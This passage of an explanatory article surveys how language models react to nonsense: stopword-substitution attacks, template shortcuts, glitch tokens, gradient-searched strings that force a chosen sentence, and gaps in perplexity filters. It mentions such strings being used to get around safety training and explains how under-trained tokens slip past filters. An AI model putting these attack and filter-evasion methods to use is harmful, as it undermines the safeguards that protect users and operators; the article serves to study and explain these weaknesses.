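Feng and colleagues attribute the confidence to training. The models had learned from sensible questions only, so nothing had taught them to become less sure when a question stopped making sense. The researchers therefore trained the models a little further, to maximise

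$$\sum_{(\mathbf{x},y)} \log f(y \mid \mathbf{x}) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{\mathbf{x}}} H\big(f(y \mid \tilde{\mathbf{x}})\big)$$

The first sum rewards right answers to normal examples. The second rewards uncertainty, measured by the entropy $H$, on the shortened examples $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Training this way barely changed accuracy on normal examples. It partly fixed the problem: the shortest reading questions that still got the same answer grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, but the shortest hypotheses grew only from 1.5 words to 2.2.

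### Shuffled words and strings of prepositions

A gentler way to damage a sentence is to shuffle its words without removing any. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) did this with the sentence-pair task in *UnNatural Language Inference* and found that models mostly gave the shuffled pairs the same labels as the originals. For 98.7% of the examples in MNLI, a standard collection of such pairs, at least one shuffled version got the correct label.

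That last figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a program that picked one of the three labels at random would get at least one of $k$ shuffled versions right with probability $1 - (2/3)^k$, which is already 98.8% when $k$ is 11. The more general finding, that shuffling usually doesn't change the label, is more worrying.

Such models may still be able to use word order. In Kauf and colleagues' test, BERT and other models nearly always scored the teacher buying the laptop above the laptop buying the teacher. More likely, the sentence-pair task seldom requires attention to order. If the premise mentions people crossing a street and the hypothesis contains "standing still", the answer is probably "contradiction" in any order. People can often do the task with shuffled words too, by mentally putting them back in order.

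Developers can train a model to use word order. In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) trained BERT-based models to mark shuffled text as invalid, and the models became significantly more sensitive to word order. Like the extra label for fooling images, this training gave the system a way to reject an input, which it previously lacked.

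Li and colleagues went further than shuffling and replaced nearly every meaningful word in a text, using a program that swaps nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs for prepositions from a list of 37. One favourable film review began "It's a tour de force, written and directed so quietly". The altered version began "It's a among de among, among and among so among", and the classifier's confidence that the review was positive rose from 92% to 94%. In a sentence-pair example, "The people are standing still on the curb" became "The within are without among on the until". The model still classified it as a contradiction of the premise, and its confidence rose from 95% to 100%.

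They tested seven kinds of model on five collections of text. On average, the program replaced 94.85% of the words it was allowed to change, and mean confidence in the original label rose from 94.67% to 97.17%. Feng and colleagues' deletion method lowered mean confidence to 89.20% on the same texts.

The search method makes the rise in confidence less strange than Li and colleagues make it sound. For each word, their program tries all 37 prepositions and keeps the one that makes the original label most probable. It then breeds combinations of these replacements, again scoring them partly by the model's confidence, so it tends to end with high confidence. The experiment shows that strings of prepositions with this effect exist for almost any text, but not that a classifier would confidently keep the same label if the prepositions were chosen at random. However, many of the strings did keep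 their label when the researchers gave them to other models, so the search was exploiting something that several models had in common.

Retraining also partly helped here. After BERT trained on 2,000 of the altered reviews as negative examples, the program could replace about 77% of the eligible words, down from 96%, and BERT's average confidence on the resulting reviews fell from 98.8% to 93.4%.

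The same group published a stronger version in 2026, *Multiobjective Simulated Annealing-Based Stopwords Substitution for Rubbish Text Attack*, whose abstract appears in SCHOLAT's *One paper has been accepted by IEEE TNNLS*. The new program uses stopwords as replacements. These are very common words, such as "the" and "of", that carry little meaning by themselves. The 2023 program added the amount of damage and the model's confidence into one score. The new one treats them as separate goals and prefers one candidate text over another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. It also occasionally accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck with the first decent result. A variant restricts the replacements by grammar, which makes the rubbish text more readable while moving its meaning as far as possible from the original.

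Li and colleagues tested seven models on six text collections and again report that predictions stayed the same while confidence rose. They conclude that language-processing models "may not fully comprehend the textual semantics", which is more cautious than their 2023 claim that such models cannot really understand sentences. The abstract adds that large language models share the weakness, but gives no figure for how often it occurs. That figure would be more interesting because a chatbot, unlike a two-label classifier, can reply that the text makes no sense.

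### Sentence patterns

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examines grammar as a shortcut. It reports that a model which answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The two sentences have nearly the same syntactic template, a recurring sequence of parts of speech (here an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb). The researchers suspected that models learn to associate such a template with a subject area, and then answer from the template instead of the words.

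They describe each example in the training data as a triple

$$x = (d, t, e)$$

where $d$ is the domain (the subject area, such as geography), $t$ is the template, and $e$ is the pair of entities involved, such as Paris and France. A template is a potential shortcut if it is much more common within one domain than in the data as a whole, so that $P(t \mid d)$ is much larger than $P(t)$. If questions of the form "Where is Paris located?" nearly always concern geography, a model can infer geography from the form.

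To test this, Shaib and colleagues built a training set in which the association was as strong as possible. They took pairs of names from a database derived from Wikipedia, covering 17 relations such as country, occupation and genre, and gave each relation one template that no other relation used. They then fine-tuned (further trained) OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on the resulting 21,606 examples. The developers of OLMo-2 publish its training data.

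Each test prompt stops where the second name should come, and the model must supply it. Of the five variants, the exact prompt is the one from training. The synonym version keeps the template and the meaning, the antonym version keeps the template but uses words of opposite meaning, and the disfluent version fills the template with random words. The paraphrase keeps the meaning but drops the template. For each variant, the table gives the researchers' illustration, then the wording they used for the country relation, with Paris as the subject. The scores are the lowest and highest among the three chatbot-style ("Instruct") models. "In domain" means that a pair appears with the template for its own relation, and "across domains" means that it appears with the template for another, such as a city and its country in the template for genres.

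| Variant | Illustration | Wording for the country relation | In domain | Across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with… | 0.92–0.94 | 0.40–0.51 |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to… | 0.91–0.93 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with… | 0.90–0.93 | 0.41–0.56 |
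| Disfluent (word salad) | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under… | 0.13–0.24 | 0.24–0.27 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and… | 0.53–0.84 | 0.44–0.63 |

Each score is the proportion of prompts for which the model gave the original partner, here "France". The antonym and word-salad rows have no right answer, so a high score there is a bad sign.

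Shaib and colleagues found that the models scored about as well with antonyms as with synonyms, which suggests that they were not using the words' meanings. Scores also fell sharply when a pair appeared in another relation's template. For the exact wording, the average fall over six models (the three above and their versions without chatbot training) was 0.51.

The famous example comes from the word-salad row, where the effect nearly vanishes. Word salad has the same sequence of parts of speech as antonyms, so if the template were enough to bring out the answer, both should score equally well. Word salad scored between 0.13 and 0.24, while antonyms scored at least 0.90. Paraphrases, which keep the meaning but not the template, also did much better than word salad. The researchers acknowledge that accuracy on word salad remained low. But by their own description, a model that relies on templates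 must have high in-domain scores on both antonyms and word salad, and the fine-tuned models scored high only on antonyms.

The antonym sentences may have scored so high because of the small words they share with the training sentences. In the country example, the antonym sentence keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" in their original places, while the word salad keeps only "to". A model that had learned to respond to those words would produce the same pattern of scores without having learned anything about parts of speech.

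The antonym sentences may also be less opposite in meaning than intended. The researchers reversed both the verb and the noun, and the two reversals roughly cancel. If to "lack a superficial detachment" from something means anything, it means to be attached to it, so a careful reader might well answer "France".

A more basic problem with the fall across domains is that the training sentences didn't specify what kind of answer was expected. To avoid giving hints, Shaib and colleagues wrote them all as vague statements that one thing is associated with another, without indicating whether the missing word should be a country, a genre or an employer. The models therefore had to learn this mainly from the wording peculiar to each relation. One of the sample errors in the paper comes from a template that was used in training to mean "is an instance of". Given Catalonia in that template, the fine-tuned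 model answered "province". This was marked wrong because the expected answer was "Spain", but "province" is quite a good answer given what the template had meant in training. The experiment shows that models can learn to treat a sentence pattern as an instruction, but it's weaker evidence that they do so when the words themselves make clear what kind of answer is expected.

Some replies to word salad are also fairly reasonable continuations. For "Fuzzy toasters sing that Massachusetts cheerfully evaporates within", the expected word was "Boston", but the model wrote "days of its passage".

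### Could it simply be memory?

A much simpler explanation for "France" is that Paris and France appear together so often in text that "Paris" may produce "France" regardless of the surrounding words. In that case, the answer doesn't depend on grammar or meaning.

Shaib and colleagues anticipate this and reply that a model that had only memorised the pairs would do well with every template, including the wrong ones, while a model that depends on templates should do well in domain and worse across domains. This is a good answer for the exact, synonym and antonym prompts. Their scores fell from above 0.90 to between 0.40 and 0.56 when the templates changed, so memory of the pairs can't have been enough.

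On the same test, scores for word salad rose slightly across domains in all three models instead of falling, from 0.13 to 0.24 in the largest. When a model answered a word-salad prompt with the expected name, the right template had given it no advantage. By the researchers' own criterion, memory is the better explanation for answers to prompts like "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

### Models as released

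The fine-tuned models had a shortcut put in front of them on purpose. To see whether ordinary training produces the same thing, Shaib and colleagues turned to FlanV2, a collection of instruction-tuning data made by slotting examples into fixed sets of templates. One of its tasks is to label tweets from a collection called Sentiment140 as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers rewrote the instructions in the same variants as before and tried them on four models as released, including Meta's Llama-4-Maverick. They got these scores:

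| Model | Synonym, in domain | Synonym, across domains | Word salad, in domain | Word salad, across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Llama scored 0.83 on word salad but only 0.33 when the instruction was a sensible rewording. The first score alone would support the view that models ignore what they read, but no account of shortcuts predicts the gap between the two. The sample may have been very small. Llama's four in-domain scores on this task, including those for antonyms and paraphrases, are 0.33, 0.67, 0.83 and 0.50. All are rounded multiples of one sixth, which is consistent with a test of six prompts. In that case, 0.83 means five out of six.

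The nonsense was also limited to the instruction. In the antonym prompts that the paper prints, the tweet is intact and the three possible labels come at the end. If the word-salad prompts have the same format, a person who saw a cheerful tweet, a garbled sentence and the words "positive, negative, neutral" would probably work out what to do, and "positive" would be a sensible answer despite the garbled instruction.

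Another reason to interpret the falls in the synonym columns cautiously is that they come partly from how the prompts were sorted, and the experiment can't show how much. Researchers seldom know which templates a released model saw in training, so Shaib and colleagues sorted prompts by the model's own performance. If the model got an example right with a given exact template, they counted that combination as in domain, and if it got it wrong, as across domains. Then they changed the wording slightly and tested again. A model will tend to do better on rewordings of prompts it has just answered correctly than on rewordings of prompts it has just failed, whatever the reason for the failure. For example, the failed prompts may have been less clear.

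The researchers could confirm training on this material for only one of the four models, OLMo-2-7B, so they call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative. On a second task, judging sentence pairs, Llama scored almost the same within and across domains with every variant, which they interpret as memorisation. It could as easily be partly competence, since Llama scored 0.84 with synonyms and 0.72 with paraphrases but only 0.53 with antonyms and 0.60 with word salad. The researchers did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and might detect the garbled instruction in the process.

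## Gibberish strings that derail or steer a model

Some strings do make a language model behave bizarrely. When users asked GPT-4 to repeat " davidjl", with a leading space, it answered "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" (Willison, *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, 2023). Copying seven letters is an easy task that requires no understanding.

GPT-4's vocabulary had a single token for the whole string. Willison suggests that it may come from davidjl123, a Reddit user who had posted 163,477 times in a forum for counting. That would matter because of how developers make tokenizers, the software that cuts text into tokens.

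### Tokens that a model hardly ever saw

Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model. In the most common method, byte-pair encoding, the vocabulary starts with single characters or bytes. A program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. A user name that occurs very often in the sample gets its own token.

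The developers then train the model, often on a different collection of text. If that collection leaves out the counting forum, the model has a token for "davidjl" but has barely been trained on it. Researchers call such a token an under-trained token, or a glitch token.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain what happens inside the model. For each token, the model has a vector, a list of numbers that it uses in place of the token's letters. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts a token's input vector when the token appears in the input. A token that never appears gets no such adjustment. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step. If nothing else changes a vector $e_0$, then after $T$ steps it has become

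$$e_T = (1 - \eta\lambda)^T e_0$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training steps and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With invented values of 0.0003 and 0.1, and 100,000 steps, the vector ends up at about 5% of its original length. When a user later types the string, the model receives a vector that carries almost no information about what the user typed. It can't fall back on the spelling, because it never receives the letters.

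The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which gave its name to *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, the post by Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) on the insults and unstable output described earlier. ChatGPT appeared to have been patched by 14 February 2023, although the strings still produced very strange behaviour in OpenAI's developer tools. A sequel, *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology*, traced the origins of such strings. SolidGoldMagikarp was another Reddit user. Other strings, such as "isSpecialOrderable" and "quickShip", came from the code behind a shopping website, apparently from the listing for an ivory or champagne-coloured dress.

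Land and Bartolo developed an automatic way to find these tokens. In most models, it is enough to look for unusually short input vectors. Other models use the same vectors for reading tokens and for predicting them. In those models even an unused token's vector changes at every step, because the model has to learn not to predict it, and the vectors of unused tokens all drift in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo therefore average the vectors of some tokens that they know to be unused, and measure how far each other vector $e$ points away from that average $u$:

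$$1 - \frac{e \cdot u}{\lVert e \rVert\,\lVert u \rVert}$$

A value near zero makes a token suspicious. The researchers then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with repetitive prompts that would get a model to repeat almost any normal token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

They typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. They confirmed 20 of 32,000 tokens in Meta's Llama 2 7B, 556 of 128,256 in Llama 3 8B, and 2,450 of 151,646 in Alibaba's Qwen1.5 32B. For OLMo, they also tested nearly the whole vocabulary and confirmed 191 tokens, compared with 175 when they tested only the suspicious 2%, so testing only the suspicious tokens misses few.

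OLMo also provides good evidence that the cause is a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. It shares a tokenizer with an older model, GPT-NeoX 20B. The tokenizer's developers built it from the same collection they used to train GPT-NeoX, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in that model. They confirmed 178 in OLMo, which was trained on different text. The models differ in other ways, including size, but models that share GPT-2's tokenizer show the same pattern. The largest GPT-2 had 67 confirmed tokens, and GPT-J, a later model from other developers that reused the tokenizer, had 200. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

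A string can get its own token without being common across the internet. StarCoder2 is a programming model whose tokenizer data is public. Several of its long tokens came from a single document that repeats dummy Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. Several Swiss German tokens came from one file of Wordle solutions.

### Current models

Under-trained tokens still appear in models newer than the ones that made them famous. Land and Bartolo found that the tokens they had identified for GPT-4 caused errors in every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o. GPT-4o's new tokenizer fixed those tokens but introduced others, including fragments of Chinese lottery advertisements. Some candidate tokens also affected Anthropic's Claude 2.1, but none affected Claude 3. In *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (January 2025), Willison relayed the finding that DeepSeek interpreted the token " Nameeee"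 sometimes as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression.

Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population". It replied with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. GPT-5 had evidently learned something about what the Abkhaz token means, but could not reproduce it. Finke also asked it four times to translate each of about 50 Chinese tokens, mostly from gambling and adult websites. GPT-5 was right every time on nearly four in ten and wrong every time on about as many. Anthropic's Claude 4 translated them all correctly, so the phrases themselves are not especially hard.

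Finke picked those tokens because their vectors were unusually long in gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with published weights and the same tokenizer as GPT-5. One reader objected that a vector's length depends on many things. This is a fair objection to inferring a token's training history from the length of its vector, but it doesn't affect the failed repetitions and translations. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) used a different score, also computed from a model's weights, and its preliminary results also flagged a cluster of Chinese lottery and gambling strings in gpt-oss-120B.

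Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *GlitchPatch*. They tested every token in ten open models, including Qwen3.8 and Google's Gemma 4, and found that between 11.9% and 19.5% of each vocabulary was faulty. But they counted a token as faulty if the model failed to repeat it exactly, spell it or count its characters. Spelling and counting are often hard for models because they process tokens, not letters. Failures to repeat ranged from about 7% to 10%. That is still far above Land and Bartolo's figures, because one failed copy was enough and the test included fragments that aren't complete characters.

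One of their examples shows how such a token could cause trouble in ordinary use. Fort Awesome makes icons for websites. When a user wrote "fort awesome", the model described an icon library. When the user left out the space, the model received the single token "fortawesome" and described a game about building forts.

Their repair also helps to establish the cause. GlitchPatch leaves the model and the user's text alone but replaces the faulty token with several well-trained ones that spell the same thing. On average this fixed 85% of the faulty tokens. Since the text is the same before and after, its meaning can't have been the problem. (The program searches for the replacement that works best. Just splitting a token into the two pieces it was merged from fixed only 38% to 44% in the three models where they tried it, so some of these strings are probably difficult however one cuts them.)

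Tang and colleagues also say that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They cite a user's bug report about endless repetition in GPT-6 and a forum post about Opus 5, which is weak evidence that an under-trained token was responsible.

None of this makes the giraffe phrase dangerous, because "giraffe", "under", "iron" and "sun" are all common words that appear many times in any large model's training data. The strings that do cause trouble are often meaningful, such as the ordinary Abkhaz word for "population".

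### Translators and picture generators

The odd passages from Google Translate mentioned earlier have a different explanation. In 2018 the news site Motherboard reported that the word "dog", typed many times and translated from Maori, came out as a warning about the Doomsday Clock and the return of Jesus. A neural translator produces a translation $y$ of a text $x$ one token at a time:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1},\, x)$$

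Each factor depends on the original text and on the translation so far. A long run of one syllable gives the system very little information, so the words already written largely determine the next one. The system then works much like a plain language model and writes something that resembles the translations it was trained on. For languages with few translated texts, a good share of those may well be religious, which would explain the prophecies. Like the headline sorter, the translator had no way to report that the input wasn't Maori.

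People have also mistaken this sort of output for a secret language. DALL-E 2, an image generator OpenAI released in 2022, drew text badly and filled signs and speech bubbles with gibberish. That year Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis, of the University of Texas at Austin, typed some of the gibberish back in as prompts. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" often produced pictures of birds, and the two researchers proposed that DALL-E 2 had a hidden vocabulary.

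Other users soon found that the same phrases could produce quite different pictures when they added a style or put the phrase in a longer sentence. Words in a vocabulary should keep their meaning after such changes, as "bird" does in "a 3D render of a bird". Critics pointed out that "Apoploe" looks like a mixture of Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names of two families of birds. The tokenizer would cut the made-up word into pieces, some of which also occur in real Latin names in captions of bird photographs.

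The philosopher Raphaël Millière supported this explanation by inventing words. He joined parts of the words for "birds" in several European languages to make "uccoisegeljaros", and image generators drew birds. A person who knows some Italian and Spanish might also guess that the word means birds. An image generator also has to draw something for any prompt, so it is not surprising in itself that a gibberish phrase produces a recognizable picture.

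### Why a search can find strings that work

People found all the strings described so far by accident or by inspecting the vocabulary. Researchers can also use a program to search for a string that makes a model do a particular thing. The classic explanations of why such searches succeed come from work on images.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy argued that many tiny effects can add up. Suppose a classifier computes a score $w \cdot x$ by multiplying each of an image's $n$ pixel values by a weight and adding the results. Someone changes every value by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If the weights have an average size of $m$, the score rises by

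$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

The change to each pixel is too small to see, but the change to the score grows with the number of pixels. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If $m$ is 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, the score rises by about 5.9. This raises a score of −3 to 2.9, which takes the probability from 5% to 95% if the classifier converts scores to probabilities the same way as the headline sorter.

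If the person instead chooses the direction of each change at random, most of the changes cancel out. If all the weights are the same size, the typical shift in the score is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.015. So there can be many ways to change an image that would fool the classifier, even though random noise of the same strength would almost never fool it.

This account doesn't fit text exactly, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount such as 1/255. But a search over a 20-token string can choose whichever of thousands of tokens helps most at each position, and the small gains can add up in a similar way.

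Another explanation is that the classifier is responding to patterns that predict the right answer but that people don't notice or use. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered photographs very slightly until a classifier put them in the wrong category, then labelled them with that category. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be classified as a cat and then labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about what cats look like, in a form that people can't see. These patterns are similar to the shortcuts in the previous section.

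The two accounts are compatible, and neither covers every case. In a reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that fooled a classifier, but a new classifier trained on those images learned nothing useful.

### Making a model say a chosen sentence

Cherepanova and Zou measured how often an automatic search could find a 20-token string that makes a chatbot produce an exact sentence chosen in advance. The search used the model's gradients, which indicate how a change to the input would affect the output. The harmless targets were 200 opening sentences from Wikipedia, 200 news headlines and 200 first sentences of work emails. They tested two sizes of Llama 2 and two of Vicuna, a chatbot based on an earlier Llama. The table gives the share of searches that found a string producing the target word for word.

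| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Work emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna 13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

Short targets were much easier. For targets of up to 10 tokens, the success rate was 91% with Vicuna 7B and 71% with Llama 2 7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, it fell below 20% with Vicuna and below 10% with Llama 2. These figures include some harmful targets, since researchers have also used strings found by search to get around safety training. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the string mainly affects the first few tokens of the reply, after which each new token depends increasingly on what the model has already written. Lengthening the string from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate with Llama 2 7B on the Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67%.

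The target also has to be something the model might plausibly write. When the researchers used random tokens as the target, fewer than 3% of searches succeeded, so the method can't reliably produce arbitrary text. A search seems to work best when the target sentence is already fairly probable.

Some failed searches produced text close to the target. The target of one search was a sentence about Moskva, an album by the Russian pop group Glukoza. The resulting string made Vicuna write that Moskva was an album by the Russian post-hardcore band Glintshake.

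With Llama 2, the successful strings made the target more probable than a plain request to repeat it did. A chatbot given a plain request may well begin its reply with "Sure, here is the sentence" instead of the target's first word, which lowers the target's probability. With Vicuna, the plain request worked better.

Most of the strings stop working after a small change. Cherepanova and Zou report in their summary that removing a single token cuts success to below 20%, and in the detailed section that removing or replacing one token disables over 70% of the strings. Changing two or more disabled over 90%. Removing the punctuation disabled 97% of the strings for Llama 2. By contrast, "a giraffe under an iron sun" is just as absurd with a full stop after it, or with an elephant in place of the giraffe.

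### Whether the strings mean anything

Some of the searched strings contain tokens related to their targets. One that made Vicuna write a sentence about announcing a unique new product contained "uniqueNEW announaching product". On average, about 2 of a string's 20 tokens also occurred in its target, but strings with more shared tokens were not reliably more successful. Strings for Wikipedia targets often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which never occurred in the targets. Presumably these tokens make an encyclopedic sentence more likely. If so, they are a textual counterpart of the invisible but predictive patterns in Ilyas's photographs.

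*Prompts have evil twins* (2024), by Rimon Melamed and colleagues, goes further than single sentences. They started from a sensible prompt $p$ and searched for a garbled string $q$ that would lead a model to give the same range of replies. To measure how close the two were, they used

$$\mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p)}\big[\log P(d \mid p) - \log P(d \mid q)\big]$$

Here $d$ is a reply that the model gives to the sensible prompt, and the formula compares how probable that reply is after each of the two prompts. The average is zero if the two probabilities are always equal. The search found a close match for many prompts, and some of these "evil twins" also worked on models that were not used in the search, which would be unlikely if they merely exploited an accident in one model's weights.

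Keyu Duan and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim, in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They turned instructions into strings that people can't read, then trained models on them. These models followed instructions about as well as models trained on the normal versions. According to their analysis, models filter out the noise and infer the meaning from the remaining words.

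In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Nathanaël Rakotonirina and colleagues analysed the tokens in gibberish strings that steer a model. The last token was often intelligible and strongly influenced the reply. Some of the other tokens were keywords loosely related to the reply, and some were fillers that the researchers could swap for unrelated tokens. They could delete a small share of these other tokens. People could pick out the most influential tokens once they had seen what the string did.

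So it is reasonable to say that a model can extract usable meaning from some text that looks like gibberish. These strings appear to work partly through the associations of the words in them, so they are poor evidence that models attach no meaning to words. They also fit poorly with the theory that models have a hidden language. Speakers of a language can combine known words into new messages, but most of Cherepanova and Zou's strings stop working when a single token is removed.

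### How rare the working strings are

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the number of possible 20-token strings is

$$32{,}000^{20} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{90}$$

This is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around $10^{80}$. With so many strings, it would be surprising if none had strange effects.

Suppose, very generously, that $10^{60}$ of these strings make a model produce a particular sentence. The chance that a random string is one of them is still only about 1 in $10^{30}$. Someone who had tried a billion random strings every second since the Big Bang would have tried about $4 \times 10^{26}$, and would have roughly one chance in 3,000 of having found one that works. Cherepanova and Zou's search took about half an hour per string on one graphics processor. It was that quick because it used gradients to find better and better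 strings, whereas a person typing silly phrases has no such guidance.

A fragile string can still have many working neighbours, meaning working strings that differ from it by one token. A 20-token string has 639,980 possible neighbours, because each of the 20 positions could hold any of 31,999 other tokens. If one in ten of them still works, the string has about 64,000 working neighbours. Working strings probably lie in large clusters, separated by much larger regions in which nothing works.

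The figure of 1 in $10^{30}$ applies to random strings, so it isn't the probability that the giraffe phrase will break something. The phrase comes from the tiny fraction of strings that are readable, where the proportion of harmful ones could be higher or lower. But choosing a sentence because it seems strange to people doesn't select for its effect on a model. Even real gibberish seldom does much unless someone has searched for a string that affects the model. Cherepanova and Zou report that when they gave the models completely random strings of tokens, the models usually replied that the question made no sense.

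### Perplexity filters

Gibberish found by search is fairly easy to detect. A perplexity filter computes each prompt's perplexity with a language model and rejects any that exceed a threshold. For Llama 2 7B, Cherepanova and Zou report average perplexities of 11.73 for searched strings, 11.56 for random strings and 4.10 for natural prompts.

These figures must be logarithms. If someone picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, with equal chances, a model can do no better on average than to give each one a probability of 1 in 32,000. That gives a perplexity of 32,000, whose natural logarithm is 10.37, so random strings could not average a true perplexity of 11.56. Converted back to perplexities, the averages are about 124,000 for searched strings, 105,000 for random ones and 60 for natural prompts. A threshold of 1,000 would easily separate the natural prompts from the other two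 groups.

In the worked example, which uses made-up probabilities, the giraffe phrase had a perplexity of about 87. If "iron" and "sun" were each ten times less probable, it would rise only to about 219. A fluent absurd sentence passes the filter because it contains only one or two surprising words, and the rest are as predictable as in any other sentence.

A stricter threshold isn't a solution. The log perplexities of natural prompts apparently had a standard deviation of 1.12. If they follow a bell curve and Llama 2 gave the giraffe phrase a perplexity of 87, a threshold low enough to reject the phrase would also reject more than a third of natural prompts.

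Perplexity filters can also miss under-trained tokens. In a 20-token message, 19 tokens might be as predictable as those in an average natural prompt, while the last is an under-trained token to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 485 million. The message's perplexity would be only about 134, because perplexity averages over all 20 tokens. The filter would therefore let through a normal question about website icons that contained "fortawesome".

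## How often chatbots answer nonsense questions

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the software engineer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and it answered two. GPT-3 gave the correct number of eyes for a giraffe, but it also answered that a foot has two eyes, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that you sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle. Lacker advised judges in Turing tests to ask some nonsense questions.

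GPT-3 then only continued text, so to get answers, Lacker began every session with OpenAI's standard sample of five quiz questions with short, correct answers. The most natural way to continue such a quiz is with another short answer. Lacker knew this, and he linked to a different opening, by Nick Cammarata of OpenAI, that got GPT-3 to reject nonsense questions. It described a conversation between a human and a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense ones.

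*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a larger test of Cammarata's idea. With a few more examples in the prompt, GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions. The one it missed was how to calculate the volume of a square, which people also get wrong. It wrongly flagged seven of 36 sensible questions, including five it had no way to answer, such as what Larry Page's email password is.

Those totals exclude eight sensible questions that the tester made by rewriting nonsense examples from the prompt. GPT-3 wrongly flagged six of them as nonsense, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" Earlier it had flagged a question about how a hard drive works, apparently because both examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. When the tester added two sensible "How" questions to the prompt, GPT-3 answered correctly. So it was partly using shortcuts picked up from a dozen lines of text.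 But it can't have relied on them entirely, because it correctly answered how many eyes a chicken has just after flagging the same question about a foot.

### Egypt and the Golden Gate Bridge

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender published a similar set of questions in *The Economist* in 2022. They asked GPT-3 when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and it answered October 2016. Hofstadter took such replies as evidence that GPT-3's fluency hid a lack of understanding.

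A LessWrong user called rictic replied with *contra hofstadter on gpt 3 nonsense*. Rictic told a later version of GPT-3 to answer nonsense questions with "yo be real", then flipped a coin before each question to choose between a real one and one of Hofstadter and Bender's. In a single session with no retries, the model reliably distinguished the real questions from the nonsense.

One of the published questions turned out not to be nonsense. Hofstadter and Bender had asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and in 2015 a Sudanese refugee had walked nearly all the way through the Channel Tunnel. Rictic left that question out. When a commenter added it to the transcript, GPT-3 invented a record of 14 hours and 45 minutes, despite the instruction.

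Another commenter objected that the instruction makes the task much easier, because it warns the model that nonsense is coming. The argument can be put in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{nonsense} \mid \text{question})}{P(\text{sense} \mid \text{question})} = \frac{P(\text{nonsense})}{P(\text{sense})} \times \frac{P(\text{question} \mid \text{nonsense})}{P(\text{question} \mid \text{sense})}$$

The last factor is how strongly a question's wording suggests that it is nonsense. Suppose, as the commenter did, that one question in 10,000 is nonsense when there is no warning, and one in three is nonsense when there is a warning. Without the warning, the wording must be about 40,000 times as likely in a nonsense question as in a sensible one for a model to reach an 80% probability that the question is nonsense. With the warning, it must be only 8 times as likely. A mix of words from two unrelated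 subjects might meet that lower threshold even if the model had no information about the content of either subject.

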